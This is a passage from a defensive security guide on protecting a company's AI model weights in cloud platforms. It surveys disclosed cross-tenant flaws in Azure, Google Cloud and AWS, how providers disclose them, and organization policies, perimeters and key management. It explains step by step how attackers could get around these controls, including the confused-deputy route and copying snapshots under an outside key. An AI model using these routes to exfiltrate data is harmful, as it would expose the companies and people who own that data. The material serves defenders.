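According to Mollema, Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry. This is hard for anyone else to check because customers had no log of the tokens or of what someone read with them. Mollema does not say which period Microsoft searched, and Microsoft has not disclosed how many of its services still use this kind of token. Expert Insights reports that Mollema worries most about internal protocols that outside researchers cannot examine.

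It took a state-backed group to steal Microsoft's key, but one researcher with a test tenant found a route to comparable power.

### Other flaws that crossed tenants

A flaw in Azure Automation, which runs customers' management scripts, opened a shorter route to the machines. Each automation account can have a managed identity, which lets it call other Azure services without a stored password. Witts (2026), in *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover*, reports that anyone with an Azure account could obtain the token for another tenant's automation identity. Microsoft researcher Shay Shavit found the flaw, and no one is known to have exploited it.

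If the AI company used an automation account to restart its model servers at night, an attacker could have used whatever permissions that account had. Companies often make those permissions broad for convenience. The tenant's own choices mattered, because an account limited to restarting two machines would have given the attacker little access. The flaw also seems to have affected accounts that accept connections from the internet. That setting is still the default, although Microsoft now recommends private networking.

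Researchers have also found at least two ways into other customers' databases in Azure Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's main database services. Wiz named the first ChaosDB. Microsoft's *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) says that a researcher reported it on 12 August 2021 and that it could expose another customer's primary key, which gives full read and write access. Security Affairs quotes Wiz's researchers, who obtained 25 secrets, used six of them and believed this had nearly given them control of the whole service. Microsoft said nobody had accessed customer data through the flaw, and told customers to replace any keys the research might have affected.

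The second flaw appeared in the same service more than four years later. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how a query to the researchers' own database let them run code on a gateway that handled many customers' requests. The gateway could reach a signing key that worked across all tenants and regions and could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. Blocking public network access did not protect a database, because the gateway enforced the block.

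Cosmos DB is an unlikely place to store a terabyte of model weights, but Entra ID stores some of its data there. Wiz calls Microsoft's internal databases "potentially accessible" but does not claim to have opened them, so it is unknown whether an attacker could have used the flaw to take over identities and, through them, machines.

Microsoft blocked the entry point two days after Wiz's report of 20 November 2025, but didn't finish removing the platform-wide key until July 2026. Until then, anyone who found another way onto the gateway might have reached the same key. Microsoft says it tested extensively for similar routes and found none. The delay is understandable, because the gateway needed the key to serve ordinary requests, and Microsoft had to replace that arrangement while keeping the service running.

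Google has had cross-tenant flaws as well. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list a critical flaw, dated 13 July 2026, in three products, including the hosted notebook service Colab Enterprise. A signed-in attacker could potentially have taken over another tenant's code repositories. If such a repository held the scripts that load the model's weights, the attacker could have changed those scripts.

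Apigee, Google's service for managing programming interfaces, had at least two such flaws. Amiad's *GatewayToHeaven* describes one that allowed reading and writing across tenants. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes another, in which an attacker planted a query that one of Google's service accounts then ran with its high privileges. Security specialists call a service that misuses its authority for someone else a confused deputy. A tenant can't prevent this with its own permissions if the deputy's authority comes from the provider.

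### A weakness in AWS's software supply

The AWS case differs in that the researchers took over a code repository, not a cloud service. Wiz's *CodeBreach* concerns the code that AWS publishes on GitHub, a site where developers share software. AWS used its build service, CodeBuild, to test changes that outsiders proposed, with a filter meant to run tests only for approved people. Because the filter was missing two characters, it accepted any account number that contained an approved one. Wiz registered such an account, got its code to run in a test, extracted a credential and made itself an administrator of the repository for the AWS JavaScript SDK, a library for programs that use AWS.

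The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, uses the same library. Wiz saw the console running a version only 18 days old. A malicious release might therefore have reached the console within weeks and could have used the credentials of any engineer who signed in. If it had used them to copy the disks, the log would have attributed the copying to those engineers.

Wiz stopped before releasing anything, so the last part of this route is untested. AWS may have checks between the public repository and the console that would have caught a bad release. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) does not settle whether it does. It attributes the problem to misconfigured projects, "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself", and reports no effect on customers. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and says it found no one else using the trick in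 its logs.

Attackers have used a closely related weakness. AWS (2025) reported that an intruder had extracted access tokens for the repositories of two AWS developer tools through CodeBuild. According to Wiz, an attacker got malicious code into a release of an AWS coding assistant, and the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typing error. A company can wait a few days before adopting a new SDK release so that others may find a problem first, but it can't choose which version of the console it uses.

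| Flaw | What the finder started with | What it opened | Time from report to public technical account | CVE entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor tokens | A test tenant | Almost any other tenant's directory | 65 days | Yes, severity 10.0 |
| Azure Automation | An Azure account | Other tenants' automation identities | At least 15 months | Yes, severity 9.9 |
| CosmosEscape | A database | Every database in the service | 252 days | None |
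| CodeBreach | A GitHub account | Control of AWS's JavaScript SDK repository | 143 days | None |

### What outside research can establish

This research is strong evidence that a route existed, since the finders demonstrated the main steps and the providers fixed the flaws. We can infer little from it about how often such flaws occur, because researchers choose which services to examine. Azure appears most often here, but that could reflect where researchers looked and what Microsoft publishes, so the count is weak evidence of which provider is safest.

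AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits researchers to accounts they own or have permission to use, and requires them to stop as soon as they come across users' data. These rules are sensible, but they mean that researchers usually have to infer the full reach of a flaw.

Researchers who find a flaw cannot show that no one exploited it before them. Only the provider has the relevant logs, and its assurance depends on how complete they are. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) points out that neither Wiz nor Microsoft has said when the vulnerable code went into service or what period Microsoft's log review covered. If the flaw existed for three years and the logs cover only the last one, a finding of "no evidence of unauthorized activity" does not apply to the first two years.

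In its CosmosEscape research, Wiz used an early version of an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities. If such tools work well, researchers should find more of these flaws, but so should attackers, who have no reason to report them.

### How customers hear about a flaw

For years, cloud providers mostly said nothing about flaws they had fixed unless customers needed to act. The CVE catalogue's rules encouraged this. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a 2019 rule allowed entries for cloud flaws that needed action by customers or others in the industry. Critics objected, including Tenable's chief executive, Amit Yoran, who accused Microsoft in Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft* of "silently" patching a flaw that anyone using its Azure Synapse service could have exploited.

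In June 2024, Microsoft promised in *Toward greater transparency* to publish CVE entries for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. The CVE catalogue's updated rules encourage this but do not require it. Google Cloud made the same promise, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

Microsoft has kept its promise some of the time. Security Point Break (2026) reported that eight critical CVE entries for Microsoft's cloud services were published together in May 2026, and none required customers to act. But CosmosEscape has neither a CVE entry nor a Microsoft advisory, as InfoQ noted. Microsoft's view of the flaw is public only through its statements to Wiz and reporters.

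An entry may also contain little information for customers. The CVE Program's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the entry for Mollema's flaw, uses its title as its description. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft as adding that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". Customers did not learn what to search for until Mollema's article appeared 13 days later. The CVE Program's *Azure Automation Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) dates from May 2025, but Shavit did not present the technical details publicly until August 2026.

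AWS has narrower rules and issues a CVE entry only for a flaw that affects customers and scores at least 4.0 out of 10 for severity. The flaw must also be likely to become public, or require customers to act or assess the impact. If AWS itself finds a serious flaw and fixes it centrally, the flaw could therefore stay private.

A flaw in Neptune, AWS's graph database, did get a CVE entry. According to GCVE, a user with ordinary database permissions might have been able to run code and reach internal service credentials, much as in CosmosEscape. Customers who had not turned on automatic updates had to upgrade. CodeBreach got no CVE entry, only a bulletin that AWS marked "Informational".

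Providers also decide which vulnerability reports to accept. Codekeeper's *'Confused Deputy' Vulnerabilities Found in Azure and Google Cloud* says that neither Microsoft nor Google properly acknowledged flaws that the researcher Justin O'Leary disclosed in May and June 2026. The Azure flaw let someone with a backup role and no Kubernetes permissions gain full control of a cluster. A company that uses Azure's backup service should assume its backup operators can reach the model weights until it has confirmed a fix.

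The United States no longer has the Cyber Safety Review Board, the body that was best placed to question providers in public. The Board's questions had led Microsoft to correct its account of the 2023 key theft. On 20 January 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that his memo removed the Board's members without naming the Board. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had hacked nine US telecommunications firms.

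Mollema found his flaw six months later, and no public body appears to have investigated how long it had existed. A June 2026 executive order directed the US Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The clearinghouse could speed up repairs, but it does not replace an investigator that can ask a provider what went wrong.

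### What a customer can still do

A company can't patch these flaws, but it can limit what some of them would open and find out sooner whether one affected it.

1. Pick out of the inventory the provider services that have standing permissions over the weights, such as automation accounts, backup services, hosted notebooks and build pipelines. Remove the ones the company doesn't need, give the rest the fewest permissions that work, and close their public endpoints. This would have helped with the Azure Automation flaw but not with Actor tokens.
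2. Read the notices that require no action. Microsoft's update guide lets customers filter these out, and that filter would have hidden Mollema's flaw. AWS's bulletin feed keeps only the last 30 days, according to AWS's *Security Bulletins*, so someone should also check the full archive. Follow the main research teams too, since Wiz published CosmosEscape without any provider advisory.
3. When a flaw affects a service that the company uses, ask the provider when the flaw first went live, what period its log review covered and whether the review included the company's tenant. A refusal is worth recording before the next contract renewal.
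4. Search the company's own logs for the whole period, and replace every credential that the affected service could read. CosmosEscape became public 252 days after Wiz reported it, so logs that the company deletes after 90 days would have been useless by then.

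## Set organization policies and service perimeters, and test where they stop

A company can limit what its own mistakes expose, even though it can't repair its provider's services. In an account that holds the terabyte of weights, several people can usually edit the bucket's policy or share a disk copy, and one mistake can give the file to an outsider. An organization policy sets limits that none of these changes can override. A service perimeter is a boundary that the provider enforces around a group of cloud resources. It blocks data from moving between services inside and outside the boundary, even when the caller has permission to move it.

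### The limits each provider offers

AWS has two main kinds of organization policy. A service control policy (SCP) caps what the users and roles in the organization's accounts can do. A resource control policy (RCP) caps what anyone can do to the organization's resources. Neither grants permissions. AWS (2024) introduced RCPs with the example of a rule that blocks every outside principal from the organization's buckets, even if a bucket's own policy allows access.

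A company that holds weights needs both service control policies (SCPs) and resource control policies (RCPs). Suppose the bucket policy in the company's account A lets account B, at another firm, read the weights. An SCP on account A doesn't restrict B's users, because SCPs apply only to the company's own users and roles, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. An RCP on account A does apply to B's users. But if an engineer in account A copies the weights to a bucket in account B, the RCP doesn't cover that bucket, as AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* explains. The company then needs an SCP that limits where its own users and roles can write.

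Google Cloud spreads the same work over four tools:

- Deny policies stop named principals from using named permissions, whatever roles they hold.
- Principal access boundary policies limit which resources a principal can reach at all.
- Configuration constraints, which Google itself calls organization policies, restrict settings. One of them limits sharing to identities from chosen organizations.
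- VPC Service Controls is Google's service perimeter. It works independently of IAM, so a request has to satisfy both.

Azure gives tenants less direct control over deny rules. Its deny assignments block an action even when a role allows it, but according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*, tenants can't create them directly. They can get them indirectly through the "deny settings" of a deployment stack, which is a group of resources that Azure manages as a unit. Azure Policy, a separate tool, checks the properties of resources. For example, it can refuse a change that opens the weights' storage account to the public internet, even if the person making the change has full rights.

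### The order in which the rules apply

| Stage | AWS | Azure roles | Google Cloud IAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse if any policy contains a deny that applies | Refuse if a deny assignment applies | Refuse if an access boundary leaves out the resource |
| 2 | Refuse unless the RCPs allow the action | Refuse unless one of the caller's roles includes the action | Refuse if a deny policy applies |
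| 3 | Refuse unless the SCPs allow it | Refuse unless the role's conditions hold | Refuse unless an allow policy grants the permission |
| 4 | Refuse unless the bucket's or the caller's own policies allow it | | |

The AWS column is based on AWS (2025), a draft of the documentation for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and the Azure column is based on Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*. Google Cloud evaluates its policies all at once and presents the stages only as a way to think about the process. The order rarely changes the outcome, because a denial at any stage is final.

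On AWS, an SCP must allow an action at every level from the top of the organization down to the account, according to AWS's *SCP evaluation*. AWS attaches a default policy at each level that allows every action. If an administrator removes it without a replacement, every action in the accounts below fails. Most companies will find it easier to leave the default in place and add specific denials.

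AWS also has permissions boundaries, which cap the permissions of a single user or role. A boundary is a poor substitute for an explicit deny. If an engineer's user and the bucket are in the same account, and the bucket's policy grants that user read access directly, the engineer can read the bucket even though the boundary doesn't allow it.

On Azure, a person's permissions are the sum of all their roles. A role can list excluded actions under NotActions, but this only removes them from that role's permissions and doesn't deny them to the person. An engineer whose first role excludes disk exports can still export disks if a second role permits it.

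According to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, Azure Policy runs rules that modify a request before rules that deny it. A modifying rule can therefore change a value that a deny rule would have blocked, and the company may not realize that anyone submitted the original value. Where several deny rules overlap, the strictest combination applies.

### Three rules for the weights

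On AWS, a company that wants to stop outsiders from getting disk copies or reading the weights bucket could start with these rules, written here in plain words:

```
Rule 1: an SCP on the account that holds the weights
  Deny     sharing snapshots, and reading them through the direct interface
  Except   for the backup role

Rule 2: an RCP on the same account
  Deny     all use of its buckets and customer managed keys
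  Unless   the caller belongs to the company's organization, or
           the caller is an AWS service acting for an account in it

Rule 3: an RCP on the same account
  Deny     reading the weights bucket
  Unless   the request comes from the company's own network
```

Rule 1 has to be an SCP because RCPs don't cover EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, or EBS, its disk service. Neither appears in AWS's list of supported services. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, from the cloud security vendor Native, counted 44 entries in AWS's documentation on 11 August 2026 and also lists neither.

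The rule blocks all sharing, including with the company's other accounts, because a blanket ban is easier to test. The backup role still has to share snapshots with a separate backup account, and rule 1 doesn't stop it from sharing them with an outside account. Rule 2 should prevent the outside account from using the key that encrypts the snapshot. But an attacker who controls the backup role could get around rule 2 by first copying the snapshot under an outside account's key, which the company's RCPs don't cover. The backup role therefore needs as much protection as an administrator.

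Rule 3 has no exception for AWS services, because only the model servers need to read the weights. Engineers will find the rule inconvenient, since they can't read the bucket from home without first connecting to the company's network.

On Google Cloud, the company can put the project that holds the weights inside a perimeter and restrict the storage and machine services there. Google Cloud says that a copy between two buckets then succeeds only if both are inside, so the perimeter covers copying out as well as reading in. Google Cloud also says that a perimeter can restrict disk snapshots, custom images, and access to the machine settings through which someone could add a login key. The company has to list each service it wants to restrict, and data can move in and out through any service left off the list as if there were no perimeter. Native calls such omissions the most common reason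 that a perimeter fails to block something.

Azure Policy evaluates requests to create or update a resource, so it isn't suited to blocking someone who only reads the weights file. The company can instead turn off public network access to the storage account and use Azure Policy to deny any change that turns it back on. To stop staff from exporting copies of disks, it has to remove the export permissions from every role they hold.

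Deny settings may not stop users from reading stored data. *Deny Assignment Not Blocking Access to Storage Account* (McWilliams, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a test user whose role allowed reading and who could still read stored files despite a deny setting. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* presents deny settings as a way to prevent unwanted changes to resources, which suggests that they were not meant to stop reads. One forum post is thin evidence, but an organization can easily repeat the test before relying on the setting.

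### Three attackers try to get past the rules

A thief with an engineer's access key and a laptop abroad might request the weights file. Rule 2 allows the request because the key belongs to someone in the organization, but rule 3 blocks it because of the laptop's network address. Rule 1 blocks the thief from sharing a snapshot, even if the engineer is an account administrator. Requests are also blocked if the thief steals the model servers' temporary credentials, as the September 2026 flaw in AWS's agent could have allowed, and uses them from elsewhere.

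The rules are much weaker if the thief can run commands on a model server. The request to read the bucket then comes from the company's own network, so rule 3 allows it. The thief still has to get the terabyte out. A copy to an outside AWS bucket would succeed unless the company has added an SCP against it, whereas Google's perimeter would refuse a copy to an outside Google bucket by default. Neither the SCP nor Google's perimeter would stop an upload to an ordinary server on the internet, because a perimeter covers only the provider's own services. To stop that, the company needs to limit the machines' outbound traffic.

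Rule 3 initially stops an intruder in the control plane who can forge credentials, because the rule depends on the network address. But the intruder can pose as an administrator in the organization's management account and detach all three rules, which leaves a change the company could notice. An intruder who controls a service behind the policy engine can bypass the rules without detaching them.

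Forgery could be particularly effective on Azure. A user's token for Azure's management interface lists the user's groups, and Azure uses them to determine the user's roles. If Azure relies on the token's list, a forger could add a group whose members own the subscription, or leave out a group that a deny assignment names. A deny assignment that covers every principal would still apply.

The provider's storage system can copy a disk directly, without sending a request. The provider also decides who is subject to the rules and can add rules of its own. AWS is testing a version of its service with a limited number of customers in which AWS writes the SCPs and RCPs and the customer can't change them. *System-protected tenant root deny assignment* (Karpuragaurai, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes how a deny assignment labeled "UnusualActivity" locked Karpuragaurai out of a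 code-signing service. The assignment applied to the whole tenant, and even an owner of the subscription could not remove it. Microsoft probably uses such blocks to contain hijacked accounts, which is a good reason to have them, but they also show that Microsoft has authority above the top of the tenant's hierarchy.

### Documented exemptions

The providers document many of the places where their limits stop. These matter most for the weights:

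| Provider | What escapes the limit | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Users and roles in the management account escape SCPs, and resources there escape RCPs | Keep weights, backups and keys out of that account |
| AWS | Service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act in a customer's account, escape both | List them, and remove the services that the company doesn't need |
| AWS | Services without RCP support, including EC2, EBS, Lambda and Bedrock | Use SCPs and the resources' own policies |
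| AWS | RCPs don't cover keys that AWS manages | Use customer managed keys |
| Azure | Azure Policy doesn't undo a bad setting that existed before the rule | Search for existing violations and fix them |
| Google Cloud | Deny policies cover only some permissions | Check Google's list before relying on one |
| Google Cloud | Perimeters don't fully control metadata, such as bucket names | Restrict it with IAM |
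| Google Cloud | Perimeters don't cover file reads over NFS or SMB, two common file-sharing protocols, on NetApp Volumes | Restrict those connections with network rules |

Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* describes the NetApp exemption, which is easy to miss. A company might keep copies of its weights on shared file storage so that many machines can load them at once. The console would show the storage service as protected, and the perimeter would protect its management interface, but a machine that could reach the file server over the network could still read the weights.

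Backup systems deserve similar attention on AWS. Native notes that AWS Backup relies heavily on service-linked roles, and a backup service needs to copy the data that the rules are supposed to keep in place. Google Cloud is more flexible because a deny rule can name all of the service agents, Google's equivalent of these roles, under a project, a folder or the whole organization. A broad denial could stop Google's services from working in the project, so the company would have to find out which agents its workload needs.

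### How a trusted service can act for an outsider

Many bucket policies grant access to one of the provider's services by name. CloudTrail, for example, needs permission to write its logs to a bucket. But CloudTrail uses the same service name for every customer, so the name alone doesn't identify the customer it is working for.

An outsider could exploit this with any AWS service that can read files from a bucket:

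1. The company's bucket policy allows the service, by name, to read the bucket.
2. The outsider opens an AWS account and sets up the same service there, but gives it the address of the company's bucket.
3. The service requests the file under its own name.
4. AWS finds that the bucket policy allows that name and returns the file.
5. The service delivers the file, or something made from it, to the outsider's account.

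The service is a confused deputy, like the Google service account in the Apigee flaw, but this time the company can prevent it. AWS can label such a request with the ID of the organization the service is working for, under aws:SourceOrgID. The second exception in rule 2 checks this label and lets the service through only when it is working for the company's accounts.

Companies also often make this rule too strict. AWS services have no organization ID, so a rule that refuses every caller from outside the organization refuses them too. According to Native, CloudTrail is one of the services commonly blocked this way. A company that made this mistake while tightening access to its weights could stop its own audit logs from arriving.

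AWS Control Tower, a tool for managing many accounts, has a ready-made RCP control that restricts buckets to the organization's principals and AWS services. It doesn't check whom a service is working for or the network. Native says companies have to write both of those rules themselves, so the control covers only part of rule 2 and none of rule 3.

### Why the limits are worth setting

The provider enforces organization policies and service perimeters and can change or bypass them, so they reliably restrict only a thief with stolen credentials. If a company worries mainly about a government that can give orders to its provider, these controls will do almost nothing for it, and time spent on the encryption keys will help more.

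Despite the objection, the limits are useful to most companies because they work against the usual thief, who has a leaked key or finds something that the company left open. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud security tools, estimates that about 30 AWS services let customers expose resources to the public by mistake, including snapshots, backups and keys.

These limits might have blocked two steps of the November 2025 intrusion that Sysdig investigated. If the public buckets that exposed the first credentials were in the customer's organization, an RCP like rule 2 would have refused the attacker's requests, and the intrusion might never have started. An SCP that denied the creation of access keys would have blocked the later step to administrator rights, even though the Lambda function the attacker rewrote already ran with those rights.

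The attacker might have found another way, since they were persistent and the function's role could do many things besides creating keys. The case also doesn't show how often thefts begin like this. But a company can write these rules in a few days, and each one forces a thief to take a less convenient route.

Organization policies protect against an insider or a tired engineer better than ordinary permissions do, because an account's administrator can change any bucket policy in the account but not an SCP or RCP that the organization has attached from above. The people who run the model every day can therefore have broad rights without being able to give the weights away.

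### Test the limits before relying on them

Organization policies are easy to get subtly wrong, so the company should test them with a dummy file and a dummy snapshot before it moves the weights in.

**1. Introduce the rules gradually.** AWS advises against attaching a new SCP or RCP to the whole organization at once. The company should move accounts into a test group one or a few at a time. It can see what an SCP might break by checking IAM's record of the services each account has recently used. IAM Access Analyzer, which finds resources that outsiders can reach, shows what an RCP would change. Google's perimeters have a dry-run mode that logs violations without blocking them. Native warns that Cloud Build, which Google customers use to build software, runs its worker machines outside the perimeter by default, so a build that reads protected data may fail when enforcement starts. Because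 a perimeter in dry-run mode doesn't protect anything, the company should make someone responsible for ending the dry run.

**2. Attempt every forbidden action.** The tester should have full permissions in the account. Otherwise a request may fail because of a missing permission, and the company will wrongly credit the new rule. It also needs a second AWS account outside the organization. For the three AWS rules, the tests look like this:

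| Attempt | Who makes it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy file from a laptop off the company's network | An account administrator | Rule 3 refuses |
| Read it from a model server | The model servers' role | It works |
| Read it after adding the outside account to the bucket policy | The outside account | Rule 2 refuses |
| Share the dummy snapshot with the outside account | An account administrator | Rule 1 refuses |
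| Read the snapshot through the direct interface | An account administrator | Rule 1 refuses |
| Share the snapshot, then try to open it from the outside account | The backup role, then the outside account | Sharing works and opening fails |
| Point an AWS service in the outside account at the dummy bucket, after allowing that service in the bucket policy | The outside account | Rule 2 refuses |
| Copy the file from a model server to an outside bucket | The model servers' role | It works, unless the company has added an SCP against it |

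The third attempt should come from the company's network if possible, so that rule 3 doesn't block it first and hide a mistake in rule 2. The last attempt will probably succeed, but it is worth running because it shows the gap to the people who must decide whether to close it.

On Google Cloud, a request that violates a perimeter returns error 403 with the message "Request is prohibited by organization's policy." A different message means something other than the perimeter refused the request. Policy Troubleshooter can show how allow policies, deny policies and access boundaries affect a particular principal, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies*. The company should also run Google's command that lists the supported methods for each restricted service, and try any method that isn't on the list.

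**3. The identities that can change the rules need protection.** On AWS, the management account matters most. It should run no workloads, and only a few people should be able to sign in, each with a hardware key. Turning off SCPs for an organization detaches all of them. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, and AWS can't automatically recover the old attachments. The company therefore needs its own copy of the policies and a list of where it attached them, both stored outside AWS.

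An account that moves to a different organization is no longer subject to the company's policies. AWS guards against this in its limited-release service with a rule called BlockOrgEscape, which blocks closing the account and accepting invitations to join organizations. Other companies can write a similar rule, which should also block leaving the organization.

On Azure, a Global Administrator can take rights over all of the tenant's subscriptions, which Microsoft calls elevating access. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation* lists a preview of directory log entries for this in January 2025 and instructions for detecting it the following month. An alert on it should page someone at any hour, because there are few routine reasons to elevate access. If the company uses deployment stacks, it can give engineers the Stack Contributor role, which doesn't let them create or delete deny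 assignments.

Google Cloud's *Deny policies* shows how to deny a permission to everyone except members of an administrators' group. Anyone who can add members to that group can exempt people from the rule without changing it, so the company should restrict control of the group as tightly as control of the policy. The same applies to the tags that determine which projects some deny rules cover.

**4. Checking for drift.** The company should compare the live rules with its saved copy every day and repeat the tests after each change to the rules, accounts or backup system. It should also repeat them every few months even if it has changed nothing, because the providers' services change. RCPs covered five AWS services at launch, and Native found 44 entries on the list of supported services less than two years later. A rule written for buckets doesn't cover services that AWS adds later, and a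 rule that names particular calls misses new calls that do the same thing. Google's deny policies handle this better where Google supports permission groups, because a rule that denies a whole group also covers permissions that Google adds to it later.

Exceptions accumulate too, usually for sensible reasons, such as a contractor who needs the bucket for a week or a build job that fails inside the perimeter. Native describes perimeter bridges, which open broad two-way access between two Google perimeters, as an alternative to narrow rules for a single caller. A bridge is quicker to set up, but a year later nobody may remember what it was for. Every exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and the test it affects should go back on the list the day it expires.

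## Keep decryption keys where the control plane cannot use them

Whoever controls the provider's management services can get around organization policies and perimeters, because the provider's own software applies them. Encryption can set a firmer limit, since a copy of an encrypted disk can't be read without the key. The strength of that limit depends on who holds the key and what the holder checks before using it.

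A master key protects each encrypted disk's data key. The table compares four ways to hold the master key, or whichever key decrypts the weights.

| Arrangement | Stolen customer credentials | Intruder in the control plane | The provider itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider manages the key | Can read the weights if the principal can attach or read the disk | Can pose as such a principal | Holds the key |
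| The customer manages a key in the provider's key service | Needs a principal that may use the key or change its rules | Can pose as such a principal | Holds the key and enforces the rules |
| An external key manager approves each use | As above, and the manager must approve | Must get approval for a stored copy, but not for a running machine's memory | Same as the intruder |
| The key goes only to a machine that passes attestation | Must get into an approved machine or change the approved list | Same, or must defeat the machine's protection | Can exploit the parts it supplies, or attack the hardware |

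### Keys in the provider's own key service

Unless the customer specifies another key, the AWS disk service uses one that AWS manages. This default costs nothing to run, but it does little to stop someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials, because any principal in the account can use the key.

The second arrangement is a customer managed key, which gives the customer less control than the name suggests. The customer writes the rules for using the key, but AWS generates the key and uses it inside hardware security modules that AWS owns. As with a signing key, the hardware makes the key hard to copy but still uses it for any request that AWS's software accepts. An intruder who can forge credentials only has to impersonate a principal that the rules allow. The rules restrict AWS itself only as far as AWS enforces them.

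A customer managed key still helps against stolen credentials if only the model servers' role may decrypt with it. A company that began with the default key has to copy its snapshots under the new key, build new disks from them, and delete the old disks and snapshots, because everyone in the account could still read the old copies.

### What an external key manager adds

An external key manager is a key store outside the provider's cloud that must approve each use of a key. AWS's *External key stores* describes how AWS's key service works with one. The manager can be a hardware device in the company's own building or software in another cloud. To attach the disk that holds the weights, the request goes through these steps:

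1. AWS's machine service asks AWS's key service to decrypt the disk's data key.
2. The key service sends a request to a proxy, a program that the customer supplies and runs. AWS signs the request with a credential that the customer created for this purpose.
3. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules the customer has written, and forwards the request to the key manager.
4. The key manager removes one layer of encryption from the data key and returns the result.
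5. AWS's key service removes the second layer with a key of its own and sends the data key to the server.

Because the data key is encrypted in two layers, neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt it alone. This improves on a customer managed key because an intruder who copied the disk and gained full use of AWS's key service would still have to request decryption from the customer's key manager.

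The key manager can therefore refuse requests, but it has little information to judge them by. The proxy can confirm that AWS's key service sent a request, but it relies on AWS to identify who is behind it. If an intruder poses as the model servers, the request looks like one from any other server starting up. The most useful rules depend on facts that the company knows independently of AWS. For example, the company's deployment system could tell the key manager how many servers it is about to start, and the manager could refuse any requests beyond that number. Limits on requests per hour would help much less, because one wrongly approved request decrypts the disk's data key and exposes the whole terabyte.

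The customer can also log every request to the proxy and the key manager on its own systems, where an intruder inside AWS can't edit the logs.

The company can also use the external key store to cut off access to its data. If the company disconnects the store, AWS can no longer decrypt anything that depends on it, although disks that are already attached keep working, as they do when a master key is disabled. If the company destroys the external key, every copy of the data left in AWS becomes permanently unreadable.

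A key manager can't protect weights that have already been decrypted. A model server must decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and anyone who controls that memory then has the weights without sending the key manager another request. That includes an intruder who controls the host software, a thief who runs a command through an in-guest agent, and the provider.

An external key manager protects copies that nobody is using, such as backups and old snapshots, from the provider. A government that ordered AWS to hand over a stored backup would get ciphertext unless the customer's key manager approved the decryption. If the government ordered AWS to change the host software and read a running server, the key manager could not prevent it.

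The company should also run the proxy outside AWS. AWS lets customers host it on a machine inside their own AWS network, which is convenient and keeps latency low. But the control plane can copy that machine's disk or change its startup script, and either could expose the credential the proxy uses to reach the key manager.

### What the gate costs in availability

AWS discourages most customers from using external key stores because, it says, the added risk to availability and latency "will, for most customers, exceed the perceived security benefits". AWS sells the standard key service that these customers would otherwise use, but its warning is sound for ordinary data, since every protected service comes to depend on the customer's own equipment.

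According to Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, AWS requires each encryption or decryption to finish within 250 milliseconds. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between the region and the key manager. A company at that limit would have about 215 milliseconds left for the proxy and the key manager. Thales, which sells key managers, measured how many requests its own product could handle before it missed the 250-millisecond deadline.

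AWS's *Monitor external key stores* recommends a key manager that can handle up to 1,800 cryptographic requests per second. The load should be manageable for a company that uses the external key only for weights, because a thousand model servers that each attach one encrypted disk need about a thousand decryptions when the whole fleet restarts. The load becomes serious if the company also encrypts its logs and customer files with that key. AWS lets customers choose a key for each resource, so the company can use the external key for the weights and a customer managed key for the rest.

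A short outage of the key manager doesn't affect running servers, because they already have their data keys. But new servers can't open their disks, so the company can't replace failed machines or add capacity. An outage is worst during a restart of the whole fleet. Keeping the same key in two key managers in different places reduces this risk but adds a second place from which someone could steal the key.

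If the company loses the external key, AWS can't recover the data. The external key also doesn't help the company leave AWS. Even with it, the company can't decrypt the data outside AWS or recreate a master key that someone has deleted from AWS's key service. A second copy of the weights with another provider therefore needs its own encryption and key.

### Release the key only to an approved machine

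An external key manager approves a request without information about which software will receive the data key. The fourth arrangement provides that information through attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which software a machine has started.

The machine has to be a confidential virtual machine, so that the host software can't read its memory. At launch, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into the machine. It later signs a report containing that measurement with a key that AMD or Intel vouches for. The host software can't forge the signature.

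Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe a design for Kubernetes clusters that releases keys this way. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops the system, so the security claims are the vendor's own. The company first encrypts the terabyte on its own machines and uploads only ciphertext. The design also lets an owner upload plaintext for the platform to encrypt, which is easier but exposes the weights to whoever controls the upload. A model server then gets the key as follows:

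1. The server starts as a confidential machine, and the processor measures it.
2. A service called the verifier sends the server a random number, or nonce. The server must include the nonce in its report, which stops a thief from reusing an old one.
3. The server creates a temporary pair of keys in its protected memory and puts the public key in the report as well. Anyone who intercepts the reply later will lack the private key.
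4. The verifier checks the signature on the report and traces the signing key back to the manufacturer. Without this check, any program could write a report.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
6. It checks that the processor's firmware is recent enough, because old firmware may have known flaws.
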